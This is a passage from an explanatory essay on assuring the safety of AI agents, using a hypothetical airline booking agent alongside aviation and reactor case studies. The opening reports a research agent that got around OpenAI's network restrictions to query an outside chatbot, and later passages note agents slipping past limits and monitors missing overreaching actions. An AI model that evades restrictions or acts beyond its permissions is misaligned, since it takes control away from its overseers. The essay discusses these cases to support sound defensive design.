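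An incident in September shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. A research agent got around OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job kept running for about two and a half hours. OpenAI can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That would have saved little time in September if most of the delay came before anyone gave the order. A safety case that cited only the 35 seconds could therefore make OpenAI's overall response look faster than it is.

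### Arguing for the answer one wants

Someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe may overlook evidence that it isn't. The loss of a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, is the standard example. In September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft type had a recent safety case, written mainly by the manufacturer, BAE Systems.

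*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that probably caused the fire. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", yet the project went ahead as if the job were finished. QinetiQ, an independent adviser, signed off on the work without checking it properly.

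*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) argues that confirmation bias makes failures like this likely, because people notice evidence that supports what they are trying to show and explain away the rest. Leveson recommends that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe, and points out that there is little good evidence that safety cases reduce accidents.

Defenders of safety cases mostly accept the danger and propose to change how people write them. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them but make them shorter, rename them "risk cases", and involve the people who operate the equipment more in writing them. *Eliminative Argumentation* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2015) asks safety-case writers to list the reasons a claim might be false and deal with each in turn. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) also asks them to search for counterevidence.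 Under this approach, the safety case includes the uploaded passport photograph as an objection from the start, and the claim fails until someone answers that objection.

This comes close to what Leveson recommends, so the remaining disagreement is partly about whether authors will search hard for reasons to reject their own systems. Other kinds of assurance have the same problem. A company can work through DO-178C's objectives as thoughtlessly as BAE Systems worked through its hazards, and without a written argument an outsider may find that harder to detect. But there are few direct comparisons between projects with and without safety cases, so the defenders cannot show that their improved versions would have saved the Nimrod.

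OpenAI does some of this searching. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI keeps several of its strongest models trying to break out of the training environment. But under OpenAI's September proposal, the people with vetoes would still be its own senior managers, and the company wants to train and sell the model. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after its tests went badly, so a bad result can stop a release. An outside reviewer who could see the evidence and publish objections would be a stronger check, if the reviewer did more than QinetiQ.

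## Design practices that reduce unintended behaviour

An outside reviewer can check a system more easily when its simplest parts determine whether the worst failures can happen. To find out whether the airline can refund more than a customer paid by card, a reviewer should only have to read the refund tool's short, ordinary code. If the answer depends on what the language model might do, the reviewer can't determine it by reading.

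### A simple controller that can take over

In *run-time assurance*, a simple component monitors a complex one and overrides it when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds before a program called Auto GCAS (Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System) levelled the wings and pulled it out of the dive.

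The complex component can be a person, a neural network or anything else that engineers can't fully verify. Its commands normally pass through unchanged. In the *Simplex architecture*, the best-known version of this design, a monitor switches control to a thoroughly checked backup controller when the system is close to an unsafe state.

The monitor has to act before the danger becomes unavoidable. A car heading for a wall is undamaged until it hits, but past a certain point no driver can save it. If the car is at distance $d$, moving at speed $v$, and its brakes can slow it at rate $a$, it can still stop only if

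$$v^2 \le 2ad.$$

A backup system must take over while the car can still stop in time. When Uber's software in Tempe detected an imminent collision, the car was at most 24 metres from the woman it hit. At 44 miles per hour, braking at seven metres per second squared, it would have needed about 28 metres to stop.

Run-time assurance is attractive mainly because a more complex primary controller doesn't make the safety part harder to verify. Engineers also don't have to verify the safety part again when the primary controller changes. An airline that updates its model every month could keep relying on last year's inspection of the refund tool, as long as nobody had changed the tool. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

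The evidence from aviation is good. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, but this is a developer's estimate, so the saves are more persuasive.

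This approach reduces the system's operating range. Engineers often can't work out the exact limit of what the backup can handle, so they prove a smaller region safe and make the monitor intervene at its edge, sometimes when there is no danger. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) ease this restriction by giving a mobile robot several backup controllers and choosing between them as conditions change. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults, and it also protected the robot from a controller trained by imitation learning.

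### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood's calculation for the Sizewell reactor multiplied the chance that the main system fails on a demand by the chance that its much simpler backup contains any fault. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains why this is valid, although multiplying the failure rates of two complex programs is not.

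The simple system, or channel, is imperfect if it contains a relevant fault. If an assessor already knows both numbers, learning that the simple channel is imperfect does not help them predict whether the complex one will fail next time.

The two channels can still share a cause of failure, such as a mistake in the requirements for both. Littlewood and Rushby add a term $C$ for this. With what they consider plausible and cautious values, the chance of failure on a demand is about

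$$C + p_A p_B = 10^{-5} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 2 \times 10^{-5},$$

or one in 50,000. Half of that comes from shared causes, so improving the channels separately could at best halve it.

The airline could use the same argument for passport leaks. Suppose tests support a claim that the agent tries to send out a passport number at most once in 100,000 requests, and a small program checks everything it sends. If assessors put the chance of a relevant fault in that program at 1%, the combined figure is one leak in ten million requests. This meets the target of one in four million, and requires testing 300,000 requests without a failure instead of 12 million. The airline would still miss its target if shared causes added more than one leak in about 6.7 million requests. If neither the testers nor the people who specified the checking program thought of photographed passports, that oversight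 could easily add that many leaks.

The one-in-ten-million figure is also an average that reflects the airline's uncertainty about whether the checking program is perfect. Most likely it is, and no leaks get through. But there is a 1% chance that it is faulty, and then the airline could have a leak every 100 days. A single leak would show that the program is not perfect, and the airline would have to replace it and start the argument again.

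Assessors can be wrong about that 1%. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, describe a method for checking that messages on a car's internal network arrive on time. Researchers "proved" it correct in 1994, and manufacturers used it on at least 20 million cars before a flaw was found in 2007. The flaw apparently caused no missed deadlines, but it could have led to an unsafe design being approved. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) examine the related difficulty that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels may not be independent. An assessor who has overrated one channel may well have overrated the other.

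### Guards around AI

Engineers traditionally expect to understand a critical component almost completely. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for learned components. They would rather minimise the need to trust the AI by surrounding it with simpler guards. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they complain that attention is moving from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI".

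A guard is easiest to trust if it doesn't need AI. A geofence, which keeps a vehicle inside a permitted area, needs only a map and the vehicle's position. A guard that keeps a car from hitting pedestrians has to detect them, which usually takes AI, so it may miss the same people as the software it guards. It can still help if it works differently enough from that software, as Volvo's own emergency braking did in simulations of the Tempe crash.

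The booking agent needs both simple guards and guards that require judgement. A simple comparison can check that a refund is no larger than the card payment. Deciding whether a bereaved customer deserves an exception takes judgement, probably from another language model, and that check would be complex and could not be perfect.

Researchers who have applied run-time assurance to language models mostly acknowledge this limit. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) puts a check between agents and the cloud systems they try to change. The check reliably enforces its procedure, but its judgement of whether a change is sensible remains probabilistic. *ADMITBench* (2026) evaluates models that advise industrial plants, using an independent program to accept or reject each proposal, and states that this does not provide the formal guarantees of a verified safety controller. *Operational Hallucination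 and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting such methods to language models an open question, because agents fail more through bad reasoning than through broken hardware.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) goes further and argues that no single layer of enforcement can be enough for these agents. It cites a benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety. They did much worse on safe behaviour (30.4%) than on safe content (68.4%), so a filter that only reads an agent's text would miss many unsafe actions. These scores come from older models, and although they show that the agents needed safeguards, they don't show that three layers would be enough. The airline needs more than one safeguard anyway, because the refund check can't stop a passport leak.

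### Limiting what an agent can do

Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted account on a computer system. Its instructions then have to become permissions and checks that the agent can't waive. For the booking agent, these might include:

| Limit | How it works | What it prevents | What it costs |
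|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent can open only the current customer's booking | Leaks of other passengers' data | Staff must handle groups who booked separately |
| Independent check | The refund tool compares the amount with the card payment | Excessive refunds, whatever their cause | No goodwill payments without staff |
| Unique payment number | The tool refuses to pay the same refund order twice | The double refund | Very little |
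| Delay | Refunds over $200 leave the next morning | Mistakes that someone spots overnight | Customers wait |
| Spending limit | The agent can pay out $20,000 a day | Runaway losses | Legitimate refunds may stop during a strike |

*Least privilege* means giving a program only the access it needs for its job. Like the other limits in the table, it works whether the agent has made a mistake, such as misreading a fare, or has the wrong aim, such as pleasing anyone who threatens to complain. But an agent with the wrong aim may look for a way round a limit, so the limit has to be outside the agent's control, unlike Replit's code freeze.

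When an agent delegates a task, it should also pass on fewer permissions than it has. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which longer chains of delegation in some hierarchies led to more unauthorised actions, even as the agents completed more tasks. In the case of the customer who claimed that a manager had promised $500, the paying agent should ignore the word "approved" in another agent's message and be able to pay only if the manager's approval is in the airline's own records.

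The order of actions matters too. If the agent books the family's new seats before it releases the old ones, a mistake in the new booking still leaves them with their original flight. The airline briefly holds twice as many seats as the family needs, which could be expensive on a full flight during a strike, but releasing the old seats first is worse for the family because a mistake could leave them with no flight.

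Few experiments have measured how much each limit reduces harm in real use. The case for the limits rests mostly on logic and on incidents that a limit would clearly have stopped. The logic is very strong for least privilege, because an agent without access to a file can't leak it. It is weaker for the overnight delay, which helps only if somebody looks at the refunds before morning.

### Stopping safely

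A stop button limits damage that the other controls miss, but agents can do more damage before it takes effect. OpenAI's halt takes 35 seconds, and in Anthropic's test of a shared system, agents sent up to 30 requests a second. At that rate, an agent could make about 1,050 more requests before it stopped. If each were a $100 refund, the airline would lose $105,000 after the order to stop. If the refund tool accepted only ten payments a minute, the airline would lose about $600. The rate limit would prevent most of the loss, and it works even before anyone notices the problem.

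Stopping also has to leave things in a safe state. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that its backup controller fly it in safe circles. Waymo's cars can stop, but they have blocked streets in San Francisco by doing so. If the booking agent stops between cancelling one flight and confirming another, the family may have no seats. The coordinating program should therefore finish or undo the current change before it shuts the agent down, unless the change itself is the danger.

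When an operator stops an agent, someone else must do its work. An airline that has moved its refund staff to other jobs will be reluctant to stop its refund agent, especially during a strike, when the agent is most likely to need stopping.

### Looking for hazards before release

Engineers have long used *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) to find problems on paper. They take each part of a system and ask how it could fail, what would follow, how anyone would notice and what would prevent it. For example, the booking agent's coordinating program could retry a refund after a timeout even though the first payment went through. The customer would get two refunds, and nobody would notice until the accounts came in. A unique payment number would prevent this.

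Pan and colleagues extend FMEA to agents by looking at four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent observes and acts, the agent's conduct, and the network of agents and people around it. The retry belongs to the second level, and an unauthorised payment belongs to the third even if every program ran correctly.

Going through parts one at a time is a poor way to find failures in which no part breaks. Leveson's method, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), applies the control model described earlier and begins with the losses that people want to avoid. The analysts draw who or what controls each process, then ask how each control action could be unsafe. There are four possibilities, which for the booking agent might look like this:

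| How an action can be unsafe | Example | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take it when needed | The agent hands an urgent case to an office that is closed | Every handover needs a person on duty |
| The controller takes it when it shouldn't | The agent refunds a voucher in cash | Cash refunds can't exceed the card payment |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent cancels a flight before it has confirmed the new one | Confirm first, then cancel |
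| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent rebooks three of four family members before the chat times out | Rebook the family as a group or not at all |

The analysts next ask why a controller might act this way. In the third row, the agent might have mistaken a provisional booking for a confirmed one. That points to a problem in the booking system's feedback, which improving the agent's reasoning would not fix.

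STPA can reveal the missing voucher rule before any customer loses or gains money, but only if someone taking part thinks of vouchers. An airline should therefore include the clerks who pay refunds in the analysis, as well as the programmers.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) reports that in comparisons with older methods, STPA found the accident causes they found and many more, often involving software or cases where nothing had broken. Supporters of the method made many of these comparisons. A longer list of hazards also doesn't prove that there will be fewer accidents, and someone has to decide which items deserve attention. For a system as small as the booking agent, a few days of this work would still cost very little compared with the $22 million test for passport leaks.

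### Breaking parts on purpose

Engineers can find some hazards more easily through *fault injection*, which means deliberately breaking or disturbing parts of a system and watching what the rest does. The airline could make the refund tool send the payment but withhold its confirmation. If the coordinating program then paid again, a single test would expose the double refund, which might otherwise take months to appear.

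Causing failures deliberately solves part of the problem with rare failures. If the payment service times out once in 100,000 requests, the airline would wait about 100 days to see how its agent handles a timeout, but an engineer can produce 1,000 timeouts in an afternoon. The results show what happens after a timeout, but not how often timeouts will occur.

Engineers tend to inject the faults they already have in mind. Amazon's support site could cope with an account system that didn't respond, but not with one that responded with invalid data. Tests for the booking agent should therefore include tools that return plausible but wrong data, such as yesterday's fares or another customer's booking. Testers should use a copy of the system where they can, because injecting faults into a live service may cause the kind of failure they are testing for.

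### Releasing in stages

Staged release limits the damage from whatever these methods miss. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) recommend starting tests in simulation and gradually increasing the system's exposure to real consequences. They stress that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together, so the stages have to test the whole team.

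Suppose an update makes the booking agent fail on 1% of requests, and staff need two days after the first failure to see the pattern and undo the update. If every customer gets the new version, about 20 more requests will fail in those two days. If only one customer in 100 gets it, the first failure will take ten days on average to appear, but staff will probably undo the update before a second one occurs.

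This protection takes time, and much more of it for rare failures. At ten requests a day, a leak that occurs once in 100,000 requests would take 27 years on average to appear. The airline will have to widen the release long before then. It should also keep the old version ready, because releasing an update in stages offers little protection if nobody can undo it.

A small release can also miss failures that occur only when many requests arrive at once, such as the backlog of requests from Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut. A trial with ten customers a day would show the airline little about how its agent system would handle the surge of requests during a strike. The airline could learn more by sending thousands of simulated requests in an hour to the whole system, including the employees who take over hard cases.

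### Fewer agents and fixed workflows

Every extra agent adds messages, shared resources and chances to lose something in a handoff. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent is fairly good. A sensible default is to use one agent and add another only for a specific reason, such as having a different model check unusual refunds.

The airline can also take decisions away from the agent. In a *fixed workflow*, ordinary code sets the order of the steps and calls the model only for those that need language or judgement. For refunds, the code would always check the customer's identity, ask the model to classify the request, calculate the amount and send it to the refund tool. The model might still misclassify a request, but it couldn't skip the identity check. MAKER, the system that solved the million-move puzzle, was an extreme case, since its model only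 ever had to decide the next move.

Developers of working agents seem to keep autonomous runs short. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and studied 20 projects in depth. It found that 68% of production agents took at most ten steps before they needed a person. Short runs give errors less chance to compound. The survey also found that 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their agents, and that reliability was the biggest challenge in development. It did not measure how much safer these practices made the agents, and models have improved a lot since.

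Fixed workflows are less flexible, for the reason Ashby gave. A workflow designed for one passenger with one ticket will either fail to help the family on its three-city trip or pass them to an employee. This can be a very good tradeoff if most requests are simple. But if the airline keeps adding branches for special cases, the workflow may become as hard to understand as the agent it was meant to control.

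When agents have to pass work on, a form is safer than a summary. The first agent would have to fill in the number of travellers, the dates, any medical or mobility needs and a reference to any required approval. An empty field for mobility needs would have prompted the question about the wheelchair. But a form, like a specification, covers only what its author thought of in advance, so the next agent should also be able to read the original conversation.

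### What a human supervisor can do

Many designs rely on a person to catch what everything else misses. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this often disappoints. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts that they couldn't automate. Operators lose practice at the job, yet they must take over when it is hardest. They also have to monitor a system that rarely fails, and even motivated people can't stay attentive to one for much longer than half an hour. Better automation makes the problem worse, because operators get less practice and see fewer failures.

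The operator in Uber's test car had this job for hours at a time. An employee who approves the booking agent's actions has a somewhat easier job because each request requires a response, but that response can become automatic. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approved 93% of requests for permission, and describes the result as approval fatigue. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users weren't paying attention, since most of the requests may have been harmless. But when people approve about 13 requests for every one they refuse, they can easily get into the habit of clicking without reading.

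Anthropic's alternative was to have a model decide which actions to block. In its tests, the model wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of real actions that had exceeded what the user wanted. This is better than no review and worse than review by a careful person, but it may be no worse than review by someone tired from handling many requests.

The airline can make the supervisor's job more realistic by asking for fewer decisions and allowing more time for each. Approving 1,000 actions at 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours. If the refund tool settles everything below $500 and leaves 50 cases a day, the clerk could spend five minutes on each and finish in just over four hours. Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss designs that require an AI system to produce output that is easy to check. The booking agent could quote the fare rule it applied next to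 each refund, so that the clerk compares two lines instead of rereading the conversation.

The airline should also measure the clerk's accuracy instead of assuming it. Airport security managers insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. The airline could similarly plant 20 improper refunds a month among the real ones, with the payment disabled, which would also give the clerk regular practice at spotting them. If the clerk approved four of them, the airline would know that human review stops roughly 80% of improper refunds, and could plan for that rate instead of 99%.

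### Safeguards that cause accidents

Each of these practices adds something that can go wrong. Sagan's study of nuclear weapons describes how the US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could confirm whether the base still existed if contact was lost. In January 1968 the aircraft caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base, carrying four hydrogen bombs. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with the station and its backup at the same moment, as they expected to happen in a Soviet attack.

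Monitors can also act at the wrong time. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that went into a series of stalls in May 1997. The aircraft rolled so fast that a monitor rejected the sensor readings as impossible, although they were real. As its designers had specified, the monitor treated the readings as a sign of a failed data connection and reset the connection, which blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

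Suppressing false alarms can also suppress real ones. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfer couldn't send commands to the pumps. An independent monitor could warn of low fuel, but another computer blocked its warning unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms.

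They recommend choosing carefully what to monitor. Low fuel in one tank is a late and ambiguous sign, but a bad distribution of fuel between tanks would show up early in the flight and rarely by accident. A false warning would also do little harm, because the crew would only run through a checklist. On Flight 903, a false alarm was dangerous and the evidence for a fault was poor, so they conclude that this kind of monitor probably should not have been there.

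For the booking agent, false alarms mainly waste staff time and patience. A check that is worth having while the agent is unreliable can become a nuisance once the agent improves. Suppose the agent makes ten wrong refunds a day at $100 each, and a check stops nine of them, saving $900. Each correct refund that the check also stops costs $15 of an employee's time, so the check saves money as long as it blocks fewer than 60 correct refunds a day, or about 6% of them. If the agent improves to one wrong refund a day, the same check saves only $90, and it has to block fewer than 0.6% of correct refunds to save money overall.

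This doesn't apply equally to every safeguard. The unique payment number almost never blocks anything legitimate, so the airline should keep it however good the agent becomes. The passport check can err on the side of blocking messages, because customers hardly ever need the agent to send them a passport number, and the airline can't take back a leaked one.
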